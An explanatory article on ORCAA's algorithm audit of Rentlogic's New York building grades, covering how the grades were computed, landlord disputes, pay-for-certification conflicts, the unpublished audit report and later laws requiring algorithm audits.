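# ORCAA's audit of Rentlogic's building grades in New York

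## How Rentlogic graded New York's apartment buildings

Yale Fox started Rentlogic in 2013. The company used the city's public records of mould, vermin, missing hot water and similar faults to grade each of New York's roughly 1.1 million residential buildings from A (best) to F (worst). Renters could look up a building's grade for free before signing a lease. ORCAA, a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited Rentlogic's formula. An algorithm audit examines whether an automated system works as claimed and whom it could harm. O'Neil also wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about the harm that unchecked algorithms do.

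Rentlogic grew out of Fox's trouble with mould in his flat. Fox told Crowe (2020), in *Rentlogic's Data-Powered Ratings for NYC Rentals*, that he found the mould soon after moving into the West Village and that the landlord refused to deal with it. He called 311, the city's line for reporting problems. An inspector confirmed the mould, and the landlord had to pay a fine. In the terms used for the grades, Fox's call was a complaint, and the mould the inspector recorded was a violation.

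### From city record to letter

Rentlogic drew on legal actions and on the records of agencies including the city's Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) and the Department of Buildings, according to Zimmer (2017), in *Here's How To Find Out If a Building Has Red Flags*. A 311 complaint becomes a violation when an HPD inspector confirms it, according to openigloo, another website with New York building records. The city sorts violations into classes. A missing peephole is a class A violation, for example, and a faulty smoke detector is class B. These classes are unrelated to Rentlogic's A and B grades.

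Fox described the next steps to Crowe. Rentlogic kept only confirmed violations from the last five years. It used these to compute what its website called "a normalized measure of a building's condition", ranked every building in New York against the others, and divided the ranking into letter grades. It set the cut-offs by graphing the data and applying a "non-arbitrary, statistical process". The formula also included the landlord's responsiveness, so an owner who fixed a fault in good time could avoid a lower grade.

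Rentlogic's grades depended on the kind of violation as well as the number still outstanding, according to *Does your your building get an A?* (2017), a blog post summarising a Wall Street Journal report. In November 2016, Fox told NYC Biz News, a student news site, that "individual incidents don't really hurt the rating" but that a pattern of negligence did.

Fox made public the sources, the time window, the ranking and the general idea of the weighting, but withheld the rest. "We don't want people to start gaming the algorithm," he told Zimmer (2016), in *Rental Site Helps You Steer Clear of Bad Landlords Using Letter Grades*. The worry is reasonable, since an owner who knew the weights could repair only the items that counted most. But without the weights and cut-offs, neither owners nor tenants could check a grade. The City of Toronto publishes the weights for its own apartment building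 scores: 3% for each high-risk category, 2% for each moderate one, 0.5% for each cosmetic one, and a deduction of 1% for an ordinary order or notice of violation. An owner there can calculate that two such orders would lower a building's score from 70% to 68%.

"Normalized" probably means adjusted for building size, because the neighbourhood figures that Zimmer reported from Rentlogic's data in 2016 were in violations per unit. For example, if one building has 10 flats and 5 violations and another has 100 flats and 20 violations, the smaller building ranks lower despite having fewer violations, because it has more per flat (0.5 against 0.2). Each new violation also changes a small building's rate more. Five more would raise the first building's rate from 0.5 to 1.0, but the second's only from 0.2 to 0.25.

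The Broadsheet, a Lower Manhattan newspaper, printed some buildings' grades beside their raw counts. At Gateway Plaza, a complex in Battery Park City, 345 South End Avenue had a B, with 18 problems recorded by HPD and 22 violations from other agencies. Its neighbour at number 375 had a failing grade, with 63 HPD problems and 38 other violations. Both towers of Independence Plaza in Tribeca had an F, one with counts of 141 and 87, the other with 283 and 113. The failing buildings had higher counts than the one with a B, as one would expect, but the counts alone do not show the cutoffs between grades.

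In July 2016, Rentlogic's figures gave about 9% of buildings an A, nearly 35% a B, 21% a C, 19% a D and 16% an F. Fox later told Crowe that a majority earned an A or a B, and took this as a sign that landlords were diligent. This is weak evidence of diligence, because when letters mark places in a ranking, the share of As and Bs depends heavily on where the company puts the cut-offs. An A also did not guarantee a pleasant flat. The Village Voice's *Plug-In Promises to Show You How Crappy That StreetEasy Apartment Listing* reports that its writer looked up several former homes and found an A for every one, though some had been "only a B- at best". It adds that city violations data tends to pick up only dire problems.

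Descriptions of Rentlogic's grading method disagree, and some of the differences probably reflect changes Rentlogic made. The D grade, for example, seems to have disappeared by the end of 2017. Tempey (2017), in *The 12 Best Landlords in Manhattan*, counted landlords' buildings under A, B, C and F only, and AlleyWatch's *This NYC Startup Just Raised $2.4M to Bring a Grading System* listed the same four grades in August 2018.

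| Date | Source | Records behind the grade | Years covered | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Zimmer | Agency data, including vermin, mould and construction violations | 8 | A, B, C, D, F |
| November 2016 | NYC Biz News | 311 complaints and violations; tenants could also post reviews | 7 | A+ to F- |
| July 2017 | Zimmer | Violations and legal actions | 8 | Letter grades |
| December 2017 | Tempey | Serious maintenance issues | 4 | A, B, C, F |
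| August 2018 | AlleyWatch | City violations plus Rentlogic's own inspections | Not given | A, B, C, F |
| September 2020 | Crowe | Confirmed violations only | 5 | A to F |

Crowe's interview is probably older than its date, because Fox presents Rentlogic's partnership with the investment firm Blackstone as news, though the company had already announced it in 2017.

It is hard to establish whether unconfirmed complaints ever counted toward the grade. In 2016 The Real Deal's *Citi Habitats partners with anti-slumlord website* described complaints as the basis for the grades, and InfoCommerce Group's *Ratings Wars* mentioned complaints and violations together. In 2018 the blog Blue Harbour Property Management quoted a press report that included the objection that Rentlogic used complaints whether or not an inspector had verified them, and Fox's reply that the algorithm ignored unverified complaints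 and gave landlords the benefit of the doubt. Rentlogic's website may have caused some of the confusion. It displayed complaints next to violations, as the property news site Inman noted in August 2018, and a visitor could easily have assumed that both counted toward the grade.

### The quarrel with landlords

Arik Lifshitz, who runs the landlord DSA Property Group, had seven similar buildings that were bought at the same time and shared a superintendent. One got an F, which Lifshitz blamed on "one resident that used to call the city on us day and night", according to Brick Underground's *A startup that rates apartment buildings drew the ire of landlords* (2018). Fox answered that only violations issued by inspectors counted, not complaints.

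That answers the objection only for false complaints, which don't lead to violations. Inspectors often come because somebody has called them, so if two buildings have identical faults, the one with a persistent caller is likely to collect more violations. When tenants have never heard of 311 or are afraid of their landlord, the faults stay off the record and the grade stays high. Neither man's account shows whether Lifshitz's F came from a persistent caller or whether that building was in worse repair than the other six.

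Rentlogic had already lost a large partner because of the objections. In September 2016 Citi Habitats, a brokerage with around 18,500 listings, agreed to send them all to Rentlogic, which would publish those for buildings with an A or a B and drop the others. Gary Malin, the brokerage's president, dismissed the idea that landlords with bad grades would hold it against the firm. The partnership lasted eight days. Citi Habitats pulled its listings on September 10 after calls from angry landlords, according to *Citi Habitats kills partnership with Rentlogic* (Cameron, 2016). InfoCommerce Group attributed the withdrawal to landlords' greater bargaining power, since a brokerage earns its fees from renters but depends on landlords for flats to show, and the city is short of flats.

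Malin now said that some owners believed the information might be wrong. Another complaint was about the seven-year window, during which a building could change hands several times. "The new landlord is kind of being punished for the old landlord's mistakes," said Daniel Charles, the brokerage's spokesman. Ronda Kaysen, a New York Times columnist whose piece Planetizen summarised, was not persuaded. She pointed out that renters live with seven years of credit history, and that a tenant who has been to housing court can end up on a screening blacklist even after winning the case.

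The window had shrunk to four years by late 2017, though no one has said that the landlords' protest was the reason. A shorter window helps new owners, but it also leaves out older failures. Tempey's ranking, which used Rentlogic's four-year data, put Pan Am Equities third in Manhattan, with As for 28 of its 32 buildings. Citing a HuffPost report, Tempey added that three people had died in the company's buildings over 15 years, most recently in 2010, in cases involving maintenance problems that inspectors had flagged but no one had fixed.

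By April 2018, Fox was testing a way for owners to contest a building's grade. The owner would hire a third-party inspector, who would walk through the building under Rentlogic's direction and determine a new grade. The company had launched these inspections by August, and Fox told Inman that the inspector worked from basement to roof through a list of standards in an iPhone app. He said property professionals, trade unions, policymakers and tenant advocates had helped draw up the list. In Geek Estate Blog's *Meet the Real Estate Tech Founder*, Fox explained that the inspections could pick up repairs that the public data had missed. The inspections were a service for owners, so a tenant who thought a grade was too generous still had to call 311 and wait for the city to respond.

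Fox also set up an 18-person council, the Multifamily Operating Standards & Assessment Improvement Council, or MOSAIC, to advise on how harshly Rentlogic should treat problems ranging from bedbugs to dangerous construction. The Real Deal's *Rentlogic adds advisory board to weigh in on landlord ratings* lists among the council's members the developer Don Peebles, a banker, the former city councilman Dan Garodnick, officers from the mayor's, comptroller's and public advocate's offices, and Lifshitz, the landlord with the F. The council had one tenant organiser, Cea Weaver of New York Communities for Change.

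### What the grades left out

Weaver was concerned that Rentlogic's formula did not account for the loss of rent-stabilised flats. At the time, many New York landlords waited for a rent-regulated flat to fall vacant, or evicted the tenant, then renovated it and raised the rent enough to remove it permanently from rent stabilisation, as the rules then allowed. "We could do it. We've tried it, we've experimented with it," Fox told The Real Deal, but the company decided against measuring these losses because it was difficult to get "a clear picture" of what went on inside a building from publicly available information. Weaver called displacement, eviction and the loss of rent stabilisation the hardest things to check in the city, and also wanted a better measure of everyday tenant harassment.

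Fox's reason is fair as far as data goes, but the gap favoured landlords who emptied a building of its regulated tenants and renovated it. Renovation clears violations, so these landlords could raise their grade, and nothing in the formula would offset the gain. Rentlogic gave an A to all 52 buildings in Stuyvesant Town-Peter Cooper Village, Blackstone's complex of more than 11,000 flats on the East Side. Yet by Tempey's account, close to half of those flats had gone from rent-stabilised to market rent since the turn of the century, much of that before Blackstone bought the complex in 2015.

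### Who paid for the letters

In July 2016 Fox complained to Zimmer that "renters never really come first" on rental websites, which typically make their money from landlords or brokers with apartments to promote. Rentlogic planned to earn its income by referring users to insurers, movers and cleaners. Two months later it still charged landlords nothing and hoped to sell its product to the city. But by 2018 the company had decided to make its money from landlords.

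Landlords paid for certification, which let them display a building's grade on signs and in marketing. AlleyWatch reported prices from $99 to $1,499, depending on the size of the building. Fox gave The Real Deal an average of about 20 cents per flat per month, or $240 a year for a building of 100 flats. The two figures are consistent if AlleyWatch's prices are yearly, but it did not specify the period. By then, 350 buildings displayed Rentlogic's letter grades, and another 500 were on a waiting list.

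New York requires restaurants to post their health grades, but Rentlogic's signs were voluntary. A passer-by could learn something from an A in the window, but a missing sign might mean an F or just that the owner hadn't paid. A few owners posted poor grades. One put up an F on a run-down building he had just acquired and applied for a better grade as work on it progressed, according to Quartz's *New signage alerts New York City renters*.

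Fox told landlords that a good letter grade would bring higher rents and fill apartments faster. That would work only if renters believed that landlords were paying for the sign and not the grade. Fox had recognized this risk by 2016, when he told NYC Biz News that some landlords had offered money to get off the site and that taking it "would also lose all of our credibility and our trust". Certification made the problem permanent, because the landlords whose buildings Rentlogic graded were now its customers. When Tempey named Stuyvesant Town's managers the best landlords in Manhattan based on Rentlogic's data, Tempey had to disclose in the article that the complex would be paying Rentlogic to display its A. No one has shown that payments changed a grade there or anywhere else, but renters could not check because Rentlogic kept the weights secret. Fox turned to an outsider to address this,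 telling The Real Deal that O'Neil would audit the algorithm behind the certifications once a year.

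## What ORCAA's audit examined and what is known of its result

ORCAA audited Rentlogic's grading algorithm, probably in the first months of 2018, but neither company seems to have published the findings. In August 2018 Fox told AlleyWatch that Rentlogic had "voluntarily" undergone an independent audit "earlier this year" to ensure that the algorithm was "fair to all stakeholders", but did not describe the tests or their results.

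Other remarks narrow the date. O'Neil announced ORCAA in July 2016 in a post on her blog, mathbabe's *Auditing Algorithms* (2016), and wrote that the firm had "no clients" yet. Fox told Geek Estate Blog that Wired had covered the audit. On 15 May 2018, O'Neil wrote in mathbabe's *ORCAA featured in MIT Technology Review* (2018) that a Wired piece from the week before had brought ORCAA inquiries. If they meant the same article, the audit was finished, or at least under way, by early May. A news item that ORCAA filed under 18 May, *This logo is like an "organic" sticker for algorithms*, also names Rentlogic among the organisations ORCAA set out to help. Neither Fox nor O'Neil gave a start date, so the work could have begun in 2017.

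It is unclear whether the yearly audits that Fox promised in October 2018 took place. They would have been useful, because Rentlogic kept changing how it graded. It launched its own inspections that summer, and by October, according to The Real Deal, it had recently added extra credit for "good landlord practices". An audit finished by May would probably have missed both changes, though it may have covered the trial version of the inspections.

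### The document nobody can read

O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, that there was only one example of the "public-facing documentation" mentioned on ORCAA's website, that it was for Rentlogic, and that the contract did not oblige Rentlogic to release it. ORCAA posted the interview, AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, in February 2020.

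No copy of the document seems to be online. ORCAA has posted news of its reports on the hiring-software company HireVue, the cosmetics brand Olay's Skin Advisor and Uber's AI governance, but has no such post for Rentlogic. Its website does show what appears to be Rentlogic's logo among those of its clients.

According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an audit report should set out what was in and out of scope, describe the algorithm, address the auditor's independence, give the level of assurance and summarise the work. For Rentlogic, the public statements of the two companies leave most of this blank:

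- **Access and data:** whether ORCAA saw the code and the secret weights, which version of the formula it examined, and which city records it used.
- **Tests:** what ORCAA measured, and whether it visited any buildings or spoke to any tenants.
- **Errors:** how often a grade was wrong, and whether the mistakes fell more on some landlords or tenants than on others.
- **Recommendations:** what ORCAA advised, and whether Rentlogic changed anything as a result.

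Nobody has linked the changes Rentlogic made later in 2018 to the audit, though they could be responses to it. Fox was already testing the inspections in April, and presented the advisory council as a way to win the confidence of landlords and tenants. The lack of an established link matters because, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) argues in a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, audits should go beyond analysis and hold the audited organisation accountable for acting on the results.

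O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that ORCAA's clients "tend to have really good and thoughtful algorithms", because companies with destructive ones would never hire an auditor. This is mildly encouraging about Rentlogic, but it is a general remark about clients, not an audit finding. It is also unclear what passing the audit would have meant. In a podcast for auditors, McGarrity and Moolla's *Cathy O'Neil, Algorithm Auditor, Author of WMathD*, O'Neil said that an audit of one company will find imperfections, but the auditor can't tell whether they are bad or "pretty good" without standards or a comparison with the company's peers. Fox described Rentlogic as the first to market, so it had few peers for comparison.

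A company's own account of its audit is also a poor substitute for the report. After ORCAA audited HireVue, critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis, according to *AI auditing* (2024). Those critics could check HireVue's statements against a report, but nobody outside ORCAA and Rentlogic can do the same with Fox's account of the Rentlogic audit.

### How ORCAA audits an algorithm

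The description of ORCAA's method closest in time to the Rentlogic audit is ORCAA's *What is a data audit?*, from January 2017. It divides an audit into four phases, each with its own questions:

1. **Data:** Is the data accurate, and does it systematically miss certain events or people?
2. **Define:** What counts as success, and does the algorithm rely on stand-ins for the thing it is meant to measure?
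3. **Build:** What kind of algorithm is suitable, and how should the builder calibrate it?
4. **Monitor:** How are the errors distributed, and does the algorithm have unintended consequences?

Several of these questions suit Rentlogic well. For example, city violations are a stand-in for a building's condition and miss faults that no one reports. The post is written for an auditor with full access to the model, but it says many of the questions still work with less access.

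ORCAA's later accounts centre on the Ethical Matrix, a table that sets the people affected by an algorithm against the ways it could fail them. The bioethicist Ben Mepham conceived the framework on which O'Neil based it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, described three steps, and slides in California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) add the choice of tests. Together they give this procedure:

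1. **Name the stakeholders.** The auditor first establishes who uses the algorithm, on whom, and for which decisions. The same formula can need a different audit in a different setting. O'Neil's example is a diabetes risk score, which helps a patient when a doctor has it and can cost an applicant a job when an employer does.
2. **Ask how the system could fail each group.** The auditor talks to members of each group about the harms and benefits they expect. O'Neil told McGarrity and Moolla that most of the work is of this human kind and that the statistics are the smallest part.
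3. **Rank the concerns.** The auditor checks whether each feared harm is happening and how serious it is, then colours the cells. Red marks a grave harm or the breach of a hard constraint, yellow a lesser ethical worry, and green no worry, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's reprint of *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. The auditor also weighs the groups against each other, since a change that spares one group an error may push errors onto another.
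4. **Choose tests and remedies.** For each serious concern, the auditor picks a measurement, a limit that the result must not cross, and a response if it does.

The result depends on whom the auditor consults. O'Neil has said that the matrix "shows you who is in power", according to DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*. At Rentlogic, an auditor who consulted only the paying customers would have heard much more about undeserved Fs than about undeserved As.

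These accounts describe ORCAA's general practice, not necessarily what it did for Rentlogic. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a memo to the OECD, O'Neil wrote that ORCAA had been using and refining its methodology for five years. This suggests that ORCAA began using it in about 2018, so the Rentlogic audit may have used an early version.

### A matrix for building grades

The table below is an illustration based on the disputes between Rentlogic, landlords and tenants, not ORCAA's own matrix. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* calls a matrix with imagined concerns a "sketch", because a real one requires interviews with each group. The colours are also guesses at how serious each concern would be.

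| Stakeholder | The grade is too good | The grade is too bad | The weights are secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| People looking for a flat | Red: they sign a lease on a flat with mould or vermin that nobody reported | Yellow: they pass over a sound flat | Yellow: they cannot check whether a landlord's payment affected the grade |
| Current tenants | Red: the owner advertises an A while faults or evictions continue | Green: the owner has a reason to make repairs | Yellow: they cannot tell how much a fault in their flat counts |
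| Landlords | Green: they fill flats faster | Yellow: a persistent caller or a previous owner's neglect costs them rent | Yellow: they cannot work out which repairs would raise the grade |
| Rentlogic | Red: renters stop trusting the letters | Yellow: landlords refuse to buy certification | Green: owners find the formula harder to game |

An owner with an undeserved F would probably want the landlords' middle cell coloured red. A tenant organiser might reply that lost rent is less serious than a child breathing mould. The auditor has to settle such disagreements before running any statistics, because the outcome determines which errors are most important for the formula to avoid.

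Fox's rule that only confirmed violations count protects landlords from false complaints, but it also lets a building keep its good grade when a real fault goes unconfirmed, perhaps because the inspector could not get in. Counting every complaint would catch more of these faults but would also punish more landlords for faults that never existed.

### Turning a concern into a test

One worry is that a grade depends on how often tenants call 311 as well as on the state of the building. O'Neil's OECD memo recommends rewriting such worries as a statement that one group would get a worse result on a particular outcome. This one could be rewritten as "It would be a problem if well-kept buildings with many callers got a C or an F more often than well-kept buildings with few callers."

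To test this, an auditor would need each building's grade on a given date, its number of 311 calls per flat, and a measure of its condition that does not depend on those calls. That measure would be the expensive part, because inspectors would have to visit randomly chosen buildings without knowing their grades and apply the same checklist to each. The auditor would also have to define "well-kept" and "many callers", and set an acceptable gap before seeing the results.

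Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectors find 200 well-kept buildings, 100 with few callers and 100 with many. Five of the buildings with few callers have a C or an F, compared with 20 of those with many. The rates of undeserved bad grades are then 5% and 20%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the auditor had set the limit at 5 points, the formula would fail. The sample size also matters, because with only 20 buildings in each group, the same rates would mean one bad grade compared with four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

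The auditor would need more than one test. The auditor could also use the same visits to count how many badly kept buildings with few callers had an A or a B, which is the error that matters most to renters. Outcomes can also be measured in more than one way. For a hiring algorithm that scores applicants, O'Neil suggests in her memo comparing men's and women's average scores, their shares in each tier, and their chances of an interview. For Rentlogic, the counterparts might be a building's place in the citywide ranking, its letter, and how long its flats stay empty. O'Neil told McGarrity and Moolla that she never runs only one test, because each definition involves a choice that someone else could reasonably make differently.

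Some difficulties would remain even with good data. An inspector sees a building on one day, while Rentlogic's formula covered several years, so a newly repaired building could still have a poor grade. This is an error only if the grade is meant to describe the building's current condition rather than the landlord's record. Tenants who are afraid of their landlord may also refuse to let an inspector in, and their apartments are among the most likely to have unreported faults.

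Fox told Inman that Rentlogic often sent inspectors to certify a building, and these inspections could have supplied part of the evidence. But the buildings were not a random sample, because owners requested the inspections and those who expected a good result had the most reason to ask. The inspectors also followed Rentlogic's instructions, and their results fed into the grade an auditor would be checking.

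### The right formula or the right grade

An auditor could have done much less work and still called it an audit. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about a university research group's work, distinguishes checking that a system does what its makers say from looking for hidden unfairness.

To check only that the formula ran as designed, an auditor could recalculate the grades from the city's records and compare them with the published ones. The auditor would need the secret parts of the formula but would not have to visit buildings. If the grades matched for both paying and non-paying landlords, renters would also have solid evidence that payments had not changed the results, at least on the day of the check.

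A formula can pass that check and still produce a misleading grade. For example, a mouldy building can get an A if its tenants never call the city. To catch the mistake, somebody has to inspect the flats or talk to the tenants. Fox's phrase "fair to all stakeholders" suggests that ORCAA's audit went beyond checking the arithmetic, but Fox did not tell AlleyWatch whether anyone had compared the grades with the condition of the buildings.

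## How the audit was publicised and who paid for it

ORCAA promoted its seal on its website, where a page dated 18 May 2018 reposted the opening of a press article. The excerpt compared the seal to organic and fair-trade labels and called it a mark for algorithms that are "accurate, unbiased, and fair". It mentioned Rentlogic but did not state whether the company had earned the seal.

A journalist wrote the phrase "accurate, unbiased, and fair", but ORCAA reposted it. O'Neil's remark in the same passage was more modest: "People don't really check that things are working." MIT Technology Review's *This company audits algorithms to see how biased they are*, from the same month, described ORCAA's audits as covering the programmers, the training data and the output, and "flagging any bias". Flagging bias is a much weaker promise than certifying that there is none. Kayser-Bril (2020) wrote in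 *The algorithm police is coming. Will it have teeth?* that ORCAA awarded the seal to algorithms it deemed "robust enough".

The coverage helped the auditor as well as the client. On mathbabe, O'Neil called the resulting inquiries "super exciting", and a reader hoped companies would one day prize the "ORCAA Seal of Approval". ORCAA was less than two years old and needed customers, so it too had a reason to want its first audits to look successful.

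### Fox's pitch

In August 2018, AlleyWatch asked Fox why investors had backed Rentlogic. The company had raised $2.4 million that year from investors including Urban.Us, Kairos and Edgar Bronfman Jr. Fox replied that Rentlogic was first to market, that it served renters and responsible landlords without favouring either, and that it held itself to "a high standard of transparency". He gave the audit as his example of that transparency, but didn't name ORCAA or mention a seal.

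The audit is an odd example of transparency because its report is unpublished, but it could still have mattered to investors. A company that sells grades needs people to trust them, and Fox could have shown investors the report in private. However, Fox said both the funding round and the audit took place "earlier this year", so the investors may have committed their money before ORCAA finished. He also didn't say that any of them had asked about the audit.

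In the same interview Fox called Rentlogic the only company relying on "objective, fact-based data", unlike review sites such as Yelp. That description fits the violations, which are public records, but the formula also depends on someone's judgement of how much a rat infestation should count compared with a broken boiler. An auditor can examine whom that judgement favours, but the formula will still depend on it.

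### What a seal can tell the public

ORCAA's audit had less public oversight than organic certification does. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture writes the organic standard, accredits the certifiers and requires a yearly inspection. Farmers pay their certifiers, much as ORCAA's clients pay ORCAA, so payment alone doesn't make a label worthless. But a shopper can look up what "organic" means, and a certifier that passes everybody risks losing its accreditation. In 2018 there was no comparable public standard for a fair building grade, and no government body supervised ORCAA.

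A seal also reduces several results to a single mark in the window, which cannot address both a renter's worry about undeserved As and a landlord's worry about undeserved Fs.

Some of a seal's value comes from who applies for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 companies have good algorithms and 40 have bad ones, and only 20 of the good ones apply. Every algorithm with a seal will then be good, even if the auditor tests nothing. The lack of a seal will mean little, because half of the other 80 companies have good algorithms too.

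Suppose the seal becomes valuable enough that 20 of the bad companies also apply. If the auditor wrongly passes half of them, 10 of the 30 sealed algorithms are bad. If the auditor wrongly passes only one in ten, 2 of the 22 are bad. So the more a seal is worth to companies, the more its value to the public depends on how well the auditor catches bad algorithms. To judge that, the public would need to know at least how many applicants failed, and why.

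Seals also go out of date, and there is no public sign that the yearly audits Fox promised continued after the first. ORCAA had still produced only one public-facing document by early 2020, so any audit in 2019 would have had to be private or an update of that document. ORCAA's news pages, which run to December 2024, have no post about a later Rentlogic audit. It is unclear whether Rentlogic is still in business. ORCAA seems to have stopped offering the seal, since its current list of services includes audit reports, bias audits, advice and training, but no seal.

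### The client pays

AlgorithmWatch asked O'Neil how a certifier can resolve its conflict of interest when it has no incentive to go against its clients' wishes. O'Neil answered that "this is hard" because the client pays and because hardly anyone understands algorithms, so people tend to trust first the algorithm and then the auditor.

O'Neil knew the payment problem from finance, where she had worked before and after the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to bundles of risky mortgages, and the banks selling those bundles paid for the ratings. In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, a 2026 SuperDataScience podcast, O'Neil called the ratings "mathematical lies" that had propped up the housing bubble, and said she founded ORCAA partly to set better standards for auditing algorithms.

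Landlords paid Rentlogic to display their grades, and Rentlogic, as the client, presumably paid ORCAA to audit the formula behind them. If so, both firms had a conflict of interest, because each took money from those it assessed. Neither company seems to have disclosed the audit fee. Renters, who had the most to lose from an undeserved A, paid neither firm and had no contract that entitled them to see the audit's results.

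O'Neil had been trying to get someone other than an algorithm's maker to pay for audits. She told AlgorithmWatch that she had urged large employers to commission audits of the hiring algorithms they used, arguing that they would be "on the hook" if something went wrong. An employer that buys an algorithm has less reason than its maker to want a flattering report. But the employers didn't believe they would be held responsible. The argument would have been even harder to apply to Rentlogic, which both built and used its algorithm. The closest equivalent to the employer would have been a tenants' group or the city.

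O'Neil also explained that the contract let Rentlogic keep ORCAA's document private because the field was so young that ORCAA had "very little leverage". A firm with many customers can refuse a client that won't publish, but in 2018 ORCAA may have had to choose between a private audit and no audit.

For the longer term, O'Neil set out four remedies:

1. Lawmakers and regulators say exactly what compliance means, for example what it takes for a hiring algorithm to comply with disability law or for a credit algorithm not to discriminate by gender.
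2. Auditors build tools that test algorithms against those rules.
3. Auditors publish their methods and regularly post the results, so that outsiders can object.
4. Companies may use only algorithms that have passed.

The first is the hardest to apply to building grades. O'Neil's examples all start from laws against discrimination, but a misleading grade can harm renters without discriminating against any protected group. Somebody would have to write a new rule, perhaps one limiting the share of badly kept buildings with an A. The third needed no new law. O'Neil pointed out that an auditor can disclose the method without disclosing the source code, so Rentlogic could have published ORCAA's method and results while keeping its weights secret.

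### HireVue and audit-washing

ORCAA later audited HireVue, whose software assesses job applicants. ORCAA announced on 12 January 2021 that the audit was live, and a week later posted a Fortune story about HireVue dropping facial monitoring "amid" an audit of its algorithms. That wording leaves it unclear whether ORCAA's work caused the change. Judging by the critics' complaint against HireVue, a company can still oversell an audit after the report is published, but publication makes it possible to catch the company doing so.

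This kind of problem is called audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. A company uses an audit to appear accountable, although the audit is too narrow, weak or private to hold it accountable. The company can do this without lying, for example by asking the auditor an easy question and then advertising the answer as if it settled a hard one.

Kayser-Bril argued that voluntary seals that companies pay for are unlikely to deter bad actors. This is probably right, and O'Neil agreed. Kayser-Bril also wanted auditors to have access to the real data and the algorithms in live use, much like hygiene inspectors who turn up unannounced in a restaurant's kitchen. The comparison is awkward for Rentlogic, which modelled its letters on the city's restaurant grades but, unlike a restaurant, could choose its auditor and keep the result private.

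There is a decent case for voluntary audits. No law required Rentlogic to have its formula examined, so without a voluntary audit in 2018 there would probably have been no outside examination. Rentlogic also chose a well-known critic of algorithms, which suggests it wanted more than easy approval. Even a private audit can uncover mistakes that the company then fixes, and renters benefit from a corrected grade even if they never hear about the audit. Auditors also need willing clients to gain experience. ORCAA had several years of experience by the time New York began to require bias audits of hiring tools, and it could sell those audits to companies.

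These arguments support having the audit done, but they don't give renters a reason to rely on it, because renters can't tell a thorough private audit from a shallow one. Nothing shows that ORCAA's audit was shallow or that its findings were bad. But Fox was asking the public to accept a conclusion without the evidence, and that part of the audit-washing complaint applies to Rentlogic.

### Audits required by law

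Several American laws now deal with audits or testing of algorithms, though none of the three below covers building grades.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Audit required? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated tools for hiring people in or from the city | Yes, a bias audit every year | In effect since July 2023 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general AI models | Yes, every year, by an independent third party | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
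| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Automated tools for employment decisions, among other things | No | Notice duties for tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |

Local Law 144 created the kind of demand for audits that O'Neil had failed to create by persuasion. ORCAA offers the required audits to both the vendors that build hiring tools and the employers that use them, and these customers still choose and pay their auditor. ORCAA shows them a mock report for an invented company so that they know what to expect.

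Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), the developer retains the auditor, who checks the developer's compliance every year. The developer therefore still pays for the audit, but it can't keep the report private.

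Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the audit report to describe the method, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the people involved. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it along with a summary. The developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing them. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about how well a large developer follows its own safety framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

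If Rentlogic had worked under rules like these, it could still have kept the weights secret, but renters could have read how ORCAA tested the grades, and Fox would have had to describe the result carefully.

Connecticut took a lighter approach. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires employers to tell applicants and employees when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them, and what kinds of personal data it uses. Employers don't have to test the tool, but a court hearing a discrimination complaint may consider the quality and results of any anti-bias testing. This gives them a reason to commission a serious audit, since a weak one would do little for them in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* adds that the state will start a pilot programme in July 2027, in which up to five approved organisations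 may assess AI models against safety standards. It also notes that Colorado's law required bias audits "until recently", so states are not all moving towards compulsory audits.

In the 2026 podcast, O'Neil was more optimistic about new laws in Illinois and Connecticut than their texts justify. She said that the laws would take effect in 2027 and that many such laws required auditing. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028 and cover only the largest AI developers, and Connecticut's rules on hiring tools don't require audits.

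### O'Neil's view in 2026

O'Neil told SuperDataScience that she had founded ORCAA expecting companies to worry that their hiring algorithms broke anti-discrimination law, and to hire her to keep them out of trouble. She said this had "not really" happened. Her private clients usually feared regulators or lawsuits, and they disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election. Rentlogic was different because its publicly stated reason for the audit was to show that its grades were fair, which matters more to a company whose product is a grade than to most others.

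O'Neil still wants companies to report on their algorithms regularly and in public. The idea came from a case against a payday lender, which she worked on for Illinois's attorney general before starting ORCAA. The lender made borrowers buy worthless insurance, which pushed the effective yearly interest rate above 500%, in a state where she put the legal limit at about 36%. She measured the harm in a graph that persuaded the judge, and the borrowers got money back. Nobody used the measure again after the case. She thinks every lender should have to publish a measure like this each quarter, and that companies with hiring algorithms should do something similar.

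A figure of this kind for Rentlogic might be the share of A-rated buildings where city inspectors found a serious violation within three months of the grade. Anyone with a list of past grades could calculate it from public records, without seeing the formula or waiting for an auditor. It would leave out faults that nobody reported, but if the share rose, renters could see that an A was becoming less reliable.

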